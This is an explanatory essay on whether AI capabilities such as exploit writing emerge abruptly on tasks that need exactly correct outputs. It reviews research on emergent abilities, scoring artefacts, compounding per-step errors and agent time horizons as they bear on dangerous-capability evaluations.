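# Do dangerous AI capabilities appear abruptly where outputs must be exactly correct?

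## What counts as an abrupt capability and as an exactly correct output

A software exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers did not intend. Writing one is an *exact task*, meaning that the output is useless to the user unless all of it works. One wrong memory address is usually enough to make an exploit useless to the attacker. Writing an essay is a *tolerant task*, meaning that the output keeps much of its value when parts of it are wrong. An essay with one wrong sentence still informs its reader about everything else.

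Several of the abilities that worry AI safety researchers seem to require exactly correct outputs. If AI systems go from failing to succeeding at such tasks with little in between, a developer could test one model, find nothing alarming, and then find the full capability in the next. If the improvement is gradual, developers can use tests to detect it before the full capability appears. Whether it is gradual depends a good deal on what people mean by "abrupt" and "exactly correct", and each phrase has several meanings that don't always apply together.

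### Basic terms

A language model is a computer system that produces text by predicting what comes next. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the training task as predicting the next word in a sequence, though the unit is usually a *token*, which is a word or a fragment of one. The model consists of numerical parameters, billions of them in large models, and training adjusts these to improve the predictions. *Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic used in training.

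*Training loss* measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the average, over all tokens in a text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Loss tends to fall smoothly. Kearns recounts that when developers increase parameters, data and compute together in the right ratios, prediction improves along a power law, which means roughly that each tenfold increase in resources removes the same fraction of the loss that is still removable. Because this improvement is smooth, a skill that appears all at once needs some further explanation.

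A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Kearns objects to the common practice of reporting benchmark scores as capabilities, because wrong answer keys, or test questions that leaked into the training data, can distort a score without changing what the model can do. Many current benchmarks test agents rather than bare models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the surrounding code that calls the model repeatedly, runs tools for it and returns the results. A better harness can also make a score jump while the model stays the same.

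A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model has a capability that could cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy among these capabilities, and says the science of testing for them is at an early stage. An *early-warning evaluation* is harder because it has to show that a dangerous capability is near before any model has it.

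The *success rate per attempt*, or pass@1, is the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it can be far higher than pass@1 when k is large. Using a successful attempt also requires picking it out from the failures, which takes a *checker*. A checker is any procedure for testing whether an output works, such as running a program the model wrote.

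### Three meanings of "abrupt"

An ability is steep against scale when its success rate, plotted against training compute or loss, stays near zero over a long range and then climbs over a short one. Researchers call an ability *emergent* when smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the measured ability as each model's average score on a stated set of tasks under a stated scoring rule, with the models indexed by size or some other quantity. A claim of emergence is incomplete without these details, because the same models may produce a differently shaped curve if the index, the tasks or the scoring rule changes.

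An ability can also jump between releases. Here progress is tracked over time, and a new system is compared with what past progress would have led one to expect. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases from many technologies, measures such jumps in years of past progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, and a new device brings it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The size of the discontinuity depends heavily on which quantity is measured. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about seven thousand years in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found only weak evidence on their cost-effectiveness, and no clear progress in it.

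AI Impacts counts a jump only if it is at least ten years ahead of trend, which makes little sense for language models because their whole record is short. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, around seven months ahead of trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and at that pace seven months is about one and a half doublings. AISI also found Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well above its earlier trends but could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one. This problem recurs whenever "abrupt" means ahead of trend, because the first point above a trend line fits a one-off jump and a lasting change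 of slope equally well.

In the remaining sense, a capability is abrupt if its practical consequences arrive suddenly. It can improve steadily for years with little practical effect, then pass the level at which it beats the alternative. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* uses computer chess as an example. Engines gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which converts rating gaps into expected results, and in 2000 a grandmaster could still expect to win 90% of games against a computer. Under the standard Elo formula, continued gains of 50 points a year would lower the grandmaster's expected score from 90% to 68% after five years, 34% after ten and 11% after fifteen. In the fifteen years before 2000, the same yearly gain would have lowered it only from above 99% to 90%. AI Impacts found no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 equal to more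 than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The essay infers that dangerous capabilities might likewise emerge suddenly from gradual progress. The chess example illustrates how this could happen, but it doesn't establish the level at which AI would overtake the alternative in any dangerous task, or whether there is a single such level.

One of these senses can easily apply without another, as an invented example shows. A developer trains seven models, each with twice the compute of the one before, and tests them on a task where each attempt costs $20, including an automatic check. A human specialist charges $100 for the same task.

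| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Success rate per attempt | Average cost of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $2,000 |
| 2 | 2% | $1,000 |
| 4 | 4% | $500 |
| 8 | 8% | $250 |
| 16 | 15% | $133 |
| 32 | 27% | $74 |
| 64 | 45% | $44 |

The success rate rises gradually with compute, since each doubling of compute at most doubles it. But if the developer releases only the smallest and the largest model, the public sees a leap from 1% to 45%. Even if all seven models come out one by one, customers have no reason to switch from the specialist until the sixth, when they have good reason to. A capability can also rise abruptly with compute but seem gradual to customers. Its success rate might shoot up within a single doubling of compute while the developer releases many versions from inside that range, each a little better than the last, and buyers take years to approve the product.

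### Four properties inside "exactly correct"

Whether a task counts as exact depends only on the value of partial success, but people who describe a task as requiring exact correctness often have up to three other properties in mind.

Whether partial success has value depends on the user's purpose. Google's v8CTF programme offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a given flaw in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A partial exploit does not earn the reward, and it is usually of little use to an attacker either.

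Whether a task's outcome is all-or-nothing is separate from how much error each step tolerates. Landing a plane short of the runway is a complete failure, but the pilot can make and correct small errors all the way to the ground. Copying out a long password is also all-or-nothing, but a single wrong character makes the whole copy wrong.

Tasks that require an exact output also differ in whether anyone can observe progress before the end. Suppose two locks each have four dials of ten digits and open only when all four digits are right. If one lock is silent, opening it by trial may take 10,000 tries. If the other clicks when a dial reaches its correct digit, forty tries are enough. Evaluators can sometimes add such signals of progress to a task. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticize earlier tests for reducing exploitation to a single outcome, often just a crash of the target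 program. Such tests give a *pass-or-fail score*, which is 1 for whatever counts as complete success and 0 for anything less. Lee and Brumley instead use a *capability ladder*, a list of intermediate achievements that software checks one by one. Their ladder has 16 rungs in five tiers, from reaching the flawed code to taking full control. Counting the rungs reached produces a *graded score*, which gives credit for partial success. The task is as exact as before, but observers can now see how far a failed attempt got. The agent can see this too, because it may submit work for grading as often as it likes and learns each time which rungs it has reached. An attacker without this grading software may get less feedback.

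The last property is how easily someone can check the output. A user can test a program in seconds by running it, but needs a laboratory to test a chemical procedure. When checking is easy, a user can try many times and keep an output that works, and a developer can train a model on its own successful attempts.

| Task | Does partial success have value? | How much error does each step tolerate? | Can anyone observe progress? | How cheap is checking? |
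|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | Little; a crash may disrupt the target but gives no control | Very little in details such as addresses | Yes, with instruments such as a capability ladder | Cheap, given a copy of the target |
| Compiled code | None until it compiles; often a good deal afterwards | Little in syntax, much in design | Yes, through error messages and tests | Very cheap for compiling, dearer for full correctness |
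| Synthesis route (the series of reactions that leads to a chemical product) | Little if the product never forms; a low yield may still be of use | Varies from step to step | Partly, by measuring intermediate products | Slow and expensive |
| Medical answer | Often considerable, but one wrong detail can make the whole harmful | High in wording, low in details such as a dose | Yes, if experts grade the separate points | Expensive, since it needs experts or patient outcomes |
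| Persuasive text | Considerable | High | Yes, as a shift in readers' opinions | Expensive, since one reader's response reveals little |

The exploit row draws on the checks that Lee and Brumley built. The other rows are judgments based on how such work usually goes, and some cases will not fit them. For example, a medical question with a single right answer is closer to an exact task than a request for general advice is.

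Exploits must be exactly right and are also easy to check, which complicates comparing them with essays. If exploit writing improved more sharply than persuasion, the cause might be that half an exploit is useless, or it might equally be that computers can test exploits by the thousand while persuasion needs human readers. Synthesis routes help separate these explanations because partial success is of little use there but checking is expensive. Ordinary code also helps, because it is easy to check but can still be useful when it contains a fault.

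### The hypothesis and its two rivals

The hypothesis is that AI systems go from failure to success more sharply on tasks that require exactly correct outputs than on tasks that tolerate some error. "Sharply" can have any of the three senses above, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A fair test would also compare tasks of similar difficulty and use scoring rules that do not predetermine the result.

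A rival explanation is that the jump comes from how the task is scored. In the simplest version, given by Zhao, a model's underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of its size, but the benchmark reports only whether that score has passed a threshold, so the reported result changes abruptly from 0 to 1. Researchers have disputed since 2023 how many reported emergent abilities arise this way. If this explanation is right, exact tasks look abrupt because people score them pass-or-fail, and a graded score on the same task should climb well before the pass-or-fail score does.

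The other answer is that the jump occurs in the model or in the world. Training may form a new internal mechanism that smaller models lack, in which case a suitable graded score should also change sharply. Or the model may improve smoothly while its effects change abruptly. Evaluators have good reason to use a pass-or-fail score for an exact task, because it records what the user cares about. An exploit that is nine-tenths finished gives an attacker no access, even if the model improved smoothly to reach that point.

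## The dispute over sudden abilities and how they are scored

The belief that language models gain some abilities suddenly comes in large part from one set of graphs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered test results for five families of models and plotted each model's score against its training compute. The paper called an ability emergent if scores stayed near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above that level. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model answers a new question without further training.

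Simple arithmetic gave one of the clearest graphs of a sudden improvement. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters began to succeed. Google's LaMDA models began to succeed at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a test of word meanings called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, which led its developers to mistakenly suspect the architecture. Google's PaLM later passed the test without the change they had proposed, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

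Some of the steepness comes from gaps in size between the models tested. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracy on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Model size roughly doubles between the first two results and grows thirteenfold between the last two, so these results can't show how steeply accuracy rose in between.

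Many of the graphs came from BIG-bench, a crowdsourced collection of over 200 tasks. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of these tasks by hand, and two team members agreed on every task they labelled emergent.

| How scores changed with scale | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | Simple arithmetic, unit conversion |
| Jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Word unscrambling, irony identification |
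| Jumped with PaLM | 42 | English proverbs, logic grid puzzles |
| Stayed at chance in every model | 45 | Program synthesis, sudoku |
| None of these | 40 | Tasks with too few questions, or with scores unrelated to scale |

This list gives very little sign that tasks demanding exactness are the ones that jump. The task labels with the highest share of jumps included truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding, while arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share. On MMLU, the humanities and social sciences jumped most, and science and mathematics least. But this is a weak test of the hypothesis, because a multiple-choice question about emotions gets the same all-or-nothing marking as one about algebra. Models also still scored at chance in 2022 on the tasks closest to exploit writing, such as program synthesis, so the graphs could not show how those scores would eventually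 rise.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that demanding an exact match on a long answer could hide steady improvement. On six tasks where scores jumped, they found that small models had been giving the correct answers more and more probability while their scores stayed flat. Berti and colleagues recount that the BIG-bench team had seen some sudden gains disappear under scores that gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer for a small error to spoil. Three tasks that required written answers also jumped under every available score, including those that gave partial credit.

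### The case for a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a general explanation. On their account, a model's error rate per token falls smoothly with scale, and researchers create the jump when they convert that rate into a score. Exact match requires every token to be right, so the chances for each token multiply together, and the chance of a perfect long answer stays tiny over a wide range of model sizes before climbing quickly. In multiple-choice grading, the model gets 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a slight shift in probability can flip the result. The jump looks sharper still when test sets are too small to catch rare successes and there are few large models to plot.

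In their main experiment, they had four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They scored the same answers in two ways. Exact match gave credit only for a perfect answer. *Token edit distance* counted the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. Where the right answer had four or five digits, exact match showed the familiar jump, while edit distance improved steadily from the smallest model to the largest. Since the answers were identical, the difference could only come from the scoring. A larger test set showed that even the small models had exact-match accuracy above chance.

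Schaeffer and colleagues could not run such queries on several other companies' models, so they turned to published BIG-bench results. BIG-bench tasks used 39 preferred scores. Only four of these showed any of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand, and over 92% of the jumps appeared under two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grading. This does not prove that the two scores caused the jumps, because if most of BIG-bench's results also used those scores, most of the jumps would appear under them anyway. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often applies several scores to one task, and that the jumps did not appear under the others.

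They also checked LaMDA directly, since its outputs were public. They took tasks where performance jumped under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the *Brier score*. This score sums the squared gaps between the probability a model gave each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created apparent jumps where nobody had reported any. When small networks compress and rebuild photographs, their error falls smoothly as the networks grow. But when the researchers instead counted how many photographs were rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the skill all at once. Networks that read handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they earned credit only for getting a whole set right.

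So scoring can produce a jump by itself. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they state explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Which jumps survive a graded score

Berti and colleagues dispute that the jumps vanished, even in the arithmetic experiment. If the right answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, the edit distance is one token although the answer is off by 7,000, so they doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. They add that accuracy on the larger test set looks smooth because the graph has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much space as a rise from 1% to 10%.

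Both observations are correct, but they concern steepness, and a logarithmic axis is mainly useful for prediction. Someone who has watched accuracy rise from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1% has some reason to expect 10% next, even though most users will notice nothing until accuracy passes that level. Wei and colleagues defined emergence as a sharp rise that nobody could have extrapolated, and in much of the dispute one side is arguing about sharpness while the other is arguing about predictability.

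In their survey, Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which BIG-bench results counted as jumps. They say the rule required the range from worst to best score to exceed 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models, and suggest that 20 times might be enough. They give the scores 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% as an example of a jump that the strict rule misses. But the range of those scores is only 8.5 times the typical step, so the 20-times rule would miss it too.

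The survey's list of tasks that jump even with partial credit is more serious, but it also has a weakness. It includes French–English translation, which researchers usually score with BLEU, a measure based on the runs of words that a translation shares with a reference text. BLEU gives partial credit, but it can fall to zero when no run of four words matches. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, it dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. A jump in BLEU is therefore poor evidence of a jump in the underlying skill. The same problem affects the three written tasks that had jumped under every score Wei and colleagues tried, since those scores included BLEU and related measures.

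Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, produced better evidence by training more than 30 models themselves, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same body of text. They plotted scores against training loss and found that models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. The multiple-choice format does not explain the threshold, because a reading test with the same layout as MMLU did not show one. Du and colleagues suspect that the threshold appears because the four sets are harder.

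The threshold persisted on the two exams when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability given to the correct option. It also persisted under the Brier score, once they had allowed for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% averages 0.75. Improving from 1.5 to 0.75 requires no knowledge of the questions, so they counted only scores below 0.75 as progress. They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results and, assuming that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options, found that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the tasks where the jump had supposedly disappeared.

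This is a strong reply for multiple-choice exams, but its relevance to exact tasks is less clear. Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, which is closer to a late start than to a leap. They also tried graded scores only on the two exams, and not on the mathematics problems, where the model has to write out the answer itself. Their evidence for a threshold that remains after rescoring therefore comes from models choosing among four options, which is very different from producing a long output without a mistake.

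Average scores may also stay flat before rising because two trends cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. Below the threshold where the average starts to climb steeply, bigger models did worse on the hard questions, while on the easy ones they first did better and then worse, so the average hardly moved. The steep climb came once performance on the easy questions began to improve again. One of the hard questions asks in which direction heat does not flow. Small models tended to overlook the "not" and use some knowledge of physics to favour the answer to the opposite question.

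When Wu and Lo used a graded score based on the probability of the correct option, a set of Persian questions no longer showed a jump, but MMLU and the BIG-bench arithmetic set still rose sharply. The arithmetic result seems to conflict with the smooth edit-distance curves of 2023, although the two results come from different models and different scores. Some of the cancelling may also come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They called a question hard if models below the threshold did badly on it. The hard group therefore included any questions those models got wrong through bad luck, and later models should do better on those anyway.

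Berti and colleagues report conflicting results from two further studies. Sun and Wang analysed leaderboard scores for thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But the models varied in architecture and training method, and pooling them would blur a threshold that each family crosses at a different size. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found sharp transitions in how well the models learned the facts, both as model size grew and as the share of biographies grew. These transitions appeared in the loss, which is not scored pass or fail. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) traces some other jumps to variation between training runs.

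By late 2026 there was little reason left to think that scoring explains all of the reported jumps in ability, or none of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some jumps and not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test for individual cases. Researchers would rescore a benchmark with a graded score, fit a curve to the models below the jump, and predict the scale at which the jump should occur. If the graded score also changes abruptly at that scale, the scoring cannot be the cause of the jump.

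### Smooth scores that do not predict

Such a test needs a graded score that changes reliably with scale, and such scores are harder to find than the arithmetic experiment suggested. Schaeffer returned to the problem a year later in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which traced each step in calculating multiple-choice accuracy from a model's raw probabilities, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

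Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. After that, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the relationship further.

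Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on how a model distributes probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40% answers correctly if the other three have 20% each, but wrongly if one of them has the whole 60%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, and for each question separately, because the errors do not average out. For any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. The Brier score, which had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results in 2023, did not solve this problem because it also depends on the wrong options.

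This gives some support to a complaint that followed the original paper. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper did not explain when abrupt improvements would come or which scores would show them, so in that sense the abilities were still unpredictable. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei lists the difficulty of prediction first among his reasons for thinking emergence is important. An exploit does not come with a list of wrong options, so this specific obstacle does not apply to it. But improvement on a graded score for exploits would still need to go together with eventual success.

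### When the world itself scores pass-or-fail

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right that strict scoring caused all the jumps on every benchmark, this would be less reassuring for exact tasks than it sounds, because the strict score is the one that matters to the user. A related doubt, from Stanford lecture slides (2026), is that many of the capabilities people care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probabilities.

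The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, illustrates this with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. She jumps steadily higher with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. Measuring how high she jumps would reveal the steady progress, but it wouldn't help her clear the hurdle any sooner. The same argument can be applied to tasks where the output is valuable only if it is exactly correct.

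1. The user gains nothing unless the whole output works.
2. The whole output works only if many separate parts are right together.
3. If each part becomes more reliable at a steady pace, the chance that all of them are right rises much more steeply.
4. So the usefulness of the model can rise steeply even though nothing inside it has changed suddenly.
5. A graded score could reveal the progress earlier, but only to someone who knows what the parts are, and people often don't know this until they have solved the task.

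Barak concludes that even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, its developer may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot. If so, the mirage argument is compatible with the worry about sudden capabilities, because a smoother score can help people foresee a capability without making its consequences more gradual.

The first premise is weaker than it appears, because real tasks often have useful intermediate stages. A program that only finds a software flaw has not produced an exploit, but a skilled attacker can write one from it, and a defender can fix the flaw. An experienced chemist might also make use of half a synthesis route. Whether a task requires exactly correct output therefore depends on the user's skill. A novice who cannot fix errors needs output that works as delivered, so the model may become useful to them all at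 once, while it has probably been getting gradually more useful to experts for some time. A sudden change is then more likely in how many people can do harm than in what the most capable people can do.

Success on a single pass-or-fail task can come suddenly even when the total across many such tasks rises evenly. An athlete who faces a hundred hurdles, each a centimetre higher than the last, clears one more for every centimetre she gains. If sixty of the hurdles were exactly one metre high, a single centimetre would bring sixty successes. Software targets presumably differ in difficulty, which should spread out the effect of better exploit writing, but programs that rely on the same defence would be like hurdles of equal height. Whether the harm comes suddenly depends on how the difficulty of real targets is distributed, which none of the benchmark studies measured.

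Barak illustrates the fifth premise with his own research. He and his colleagues trained networks to compute parities, that is, to decide whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd or even. The error and the loss both dropped abruptly, so even the loss, the usual smooth measure, gave no warning. The weights connecting the network to the relevant digits had been growing gradually, but an observer had to know which digits were relevant to track them. Progress is easier to track in exploit writing, because people have been doing it for decades and know its stages. Lee and Brumley used that knowledge to build a ladder with 16 rungs. The premise has more force for a task that no human has yet carried out, since nobody could say with confidence what the rungs should be.

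## How small errors add up when every step must be right

For an idealized task, simple arithmetic shows how steeply success rises when many parts must be right together.

Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each step wrong with probability e. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes mistakes elsewhere no more or less likely, and that the model can't repair a mistake. The model then succeeds only if it gets every step right, and the probabilities multiply:

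success rate = (1 − e)^L ≈ exp(−Le)

The approximation works when e is small. Le is the average number of mistakes per attempt, so a model that averages one mistake per attempt still makes none in about 37% of its attempts.

With 100 steps, a model that gets 95.5% of steps right completes the task about 1% of the time. At 99.3% it succeeds half the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Over this range, the share of correct steps rises by less than five percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues multiplied per-step accuracy in the same way to explain apparent jumps under exact-match scoring.

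### The same curve on two axes

The formula is often taken to mean that longer exact tasks produce sharper jumps. Whether they do depends on the horizontal axis.

| Steps in the task | Error rate per step at 5% success | At 50% success | At 95% success | Cut in errors from 5% to 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 6.7% | 0.51% | 51-fold |
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.69% | 0.051% | 58-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.069% | 0.0051% | 58-fold |

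Success rises more steeply with step accuracy as tasks get longer. To raise success from 5% to 95%, step accuracy must increase by about 25 percentage points on the ten-step task, 3 points on the hundred-step task, and 0.3 points on the thousand-step task.

But step accuracy is a poor measure of progress near 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of the mistakes, even though it looks like a small change. Plotting success against the logarithm of the error rate fixes this, because equal distances then represent equal proportional cuts in errors. The approximate formula depends only on the product of L and e, so making a task ten times longer has the same effect as making errors ten times more common. On this axis, a longer task shifts the curve without changing its shape. At any task length, going from 1% to 50% success takes a 6.6-fold cut in errors (ln 100 divided by ln 2), and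 going from 5% to 95% takes a 58-fold cut. The ten-step task departs slightly from this pattern because the approximation is rough when errors are common.

Which axis is more relevant depends on how errors fall as training compute grows. If they fall as a power of compute, each tenfold increase in compute cuts them by the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundredfold increase cuts errors tenfold. The thousand-step task then needs a hundred times more compute than the hundred-step task to reach any given success rate. But both tasks need about 44 times more compute to go from 1% to 50% success, and about 3,400 times more to go from 5% to 95%. So under this assumption, success on longer exact tasks comes later, but not more abruptly. It would come more abruptly if each doubling of compute removed a fixed number of percentage points from the error rate, but errors can't fall like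 that for long without reaching zero.

The curve also makes early gains easier than later ones. Cutting errors threefold raises success from one in a million to one in a hundred, while going from 50% to 95% requires cutting them more than thirteenfold. A model can therefore go quickly from apparently hopeless to occasionally successful and still be far from reliable. This is a bigger problem for people defending against misuse than for companies that want to automate their accounts, because an attacker may need only one success.

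In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. With step accuracy p, that length is ln(s)/ln(p). Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, even when step accuracy barely changes. They argue that progress can therefore seem to slow on short benchmarks while the length of task that models can complete still grows exponentially.

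### Errors within a single run

The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

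All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model tested this way, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would take about 69 turns to reach that point.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that the model's earlier answers contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns if their history was correct, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before answering did not show the effect.

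If a model can't repair its mistakes, self-conditioning doesn't affect its pass-or-fail score on an exact task, because the first mistake has already ruined the output. Later errors lower only a graded score. Self-conditioning does matter when recovery is possible, because a model that continues its own mistakes is less likely to fix them. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning.

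Their comparison of leading 2025 models shows how a small difference in accuracy per step can greatly change the length of task a model can complete. The researchers had each model add up a list of numbers in one turn and looked for the longest list it could handle with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini about one in 540. The two models' step accuracies would then differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, although GPT-5 could handle a list eighteen times as long.

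In other experiments, success fell faster with length than the formula predicts. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had five models do repetitive work without tools, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. On all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high up to some length and then fell faster than a constant error rate allows. The drop came at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 steps. It is surprising in the letter task, where independent errors would be a natural expectation because each letter can be replaced without looking at the others.

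A cliff of this kind also makes success rise more abruptly as models improve. One curve that fitted well replaces the exponent in the basic formula with a power of the output length L, giving exp(−(L/M)^k), where M is a length that grows as models improve. If k is 1, the error rate is constant and M must grow 58-fold to take success from 5% to 95%. If k is 2, errors become more common as the output gets longer, and M must grow only 7.6-fold. Hou and colleagues leave the cause of the cliff open, and their tasks are much more monotonous than writing software.

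*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks and found that the basic formula fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations. The other eight were closer to cliffs. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of attempts with eight links and 13% with sixteen. With a constant error rate, it would have succeeded on 76% at sixteen, so this is a cliff too, although the percentages suggest only about fifteen attempts at each length.

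Mittal also reports that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and takes this as evidence that the failure rate rises during a run. But agents rarely recovered after a first mistake, so the last third would include more agents that had already made one. Average accuracy would then fall even if the chance of a first mistake were the same at every step.

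Correlated errors can also flatten the curve. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond pass@1* that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps in a hundred-step task. If the mistakes are independent, 37% of its attempts are flawless. If the model misreads the instructions in one-tenth of its attempts and makes all its mistakes there, 90% are flawless. Clustering therefore raises the success rate for a given average error rate. It also makes progress more gradual if good and bad attempts improve at the same pace, because the overall curve then averages several copies of the basic curve, each shifted to a different position.

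### Half-lives and mixed difficulty

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so researchers often use the time a skilled person would need as a stand-in for the number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, gives agents software tasks with known human completion times. A model's *time horizon* is the human completion time of tasks on which it has a 50% success rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then works like a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It should succeed on 80% of tasks about a third as long as its horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated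 horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought this was close enough, given how noisy the estimates were, and took it as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the task.

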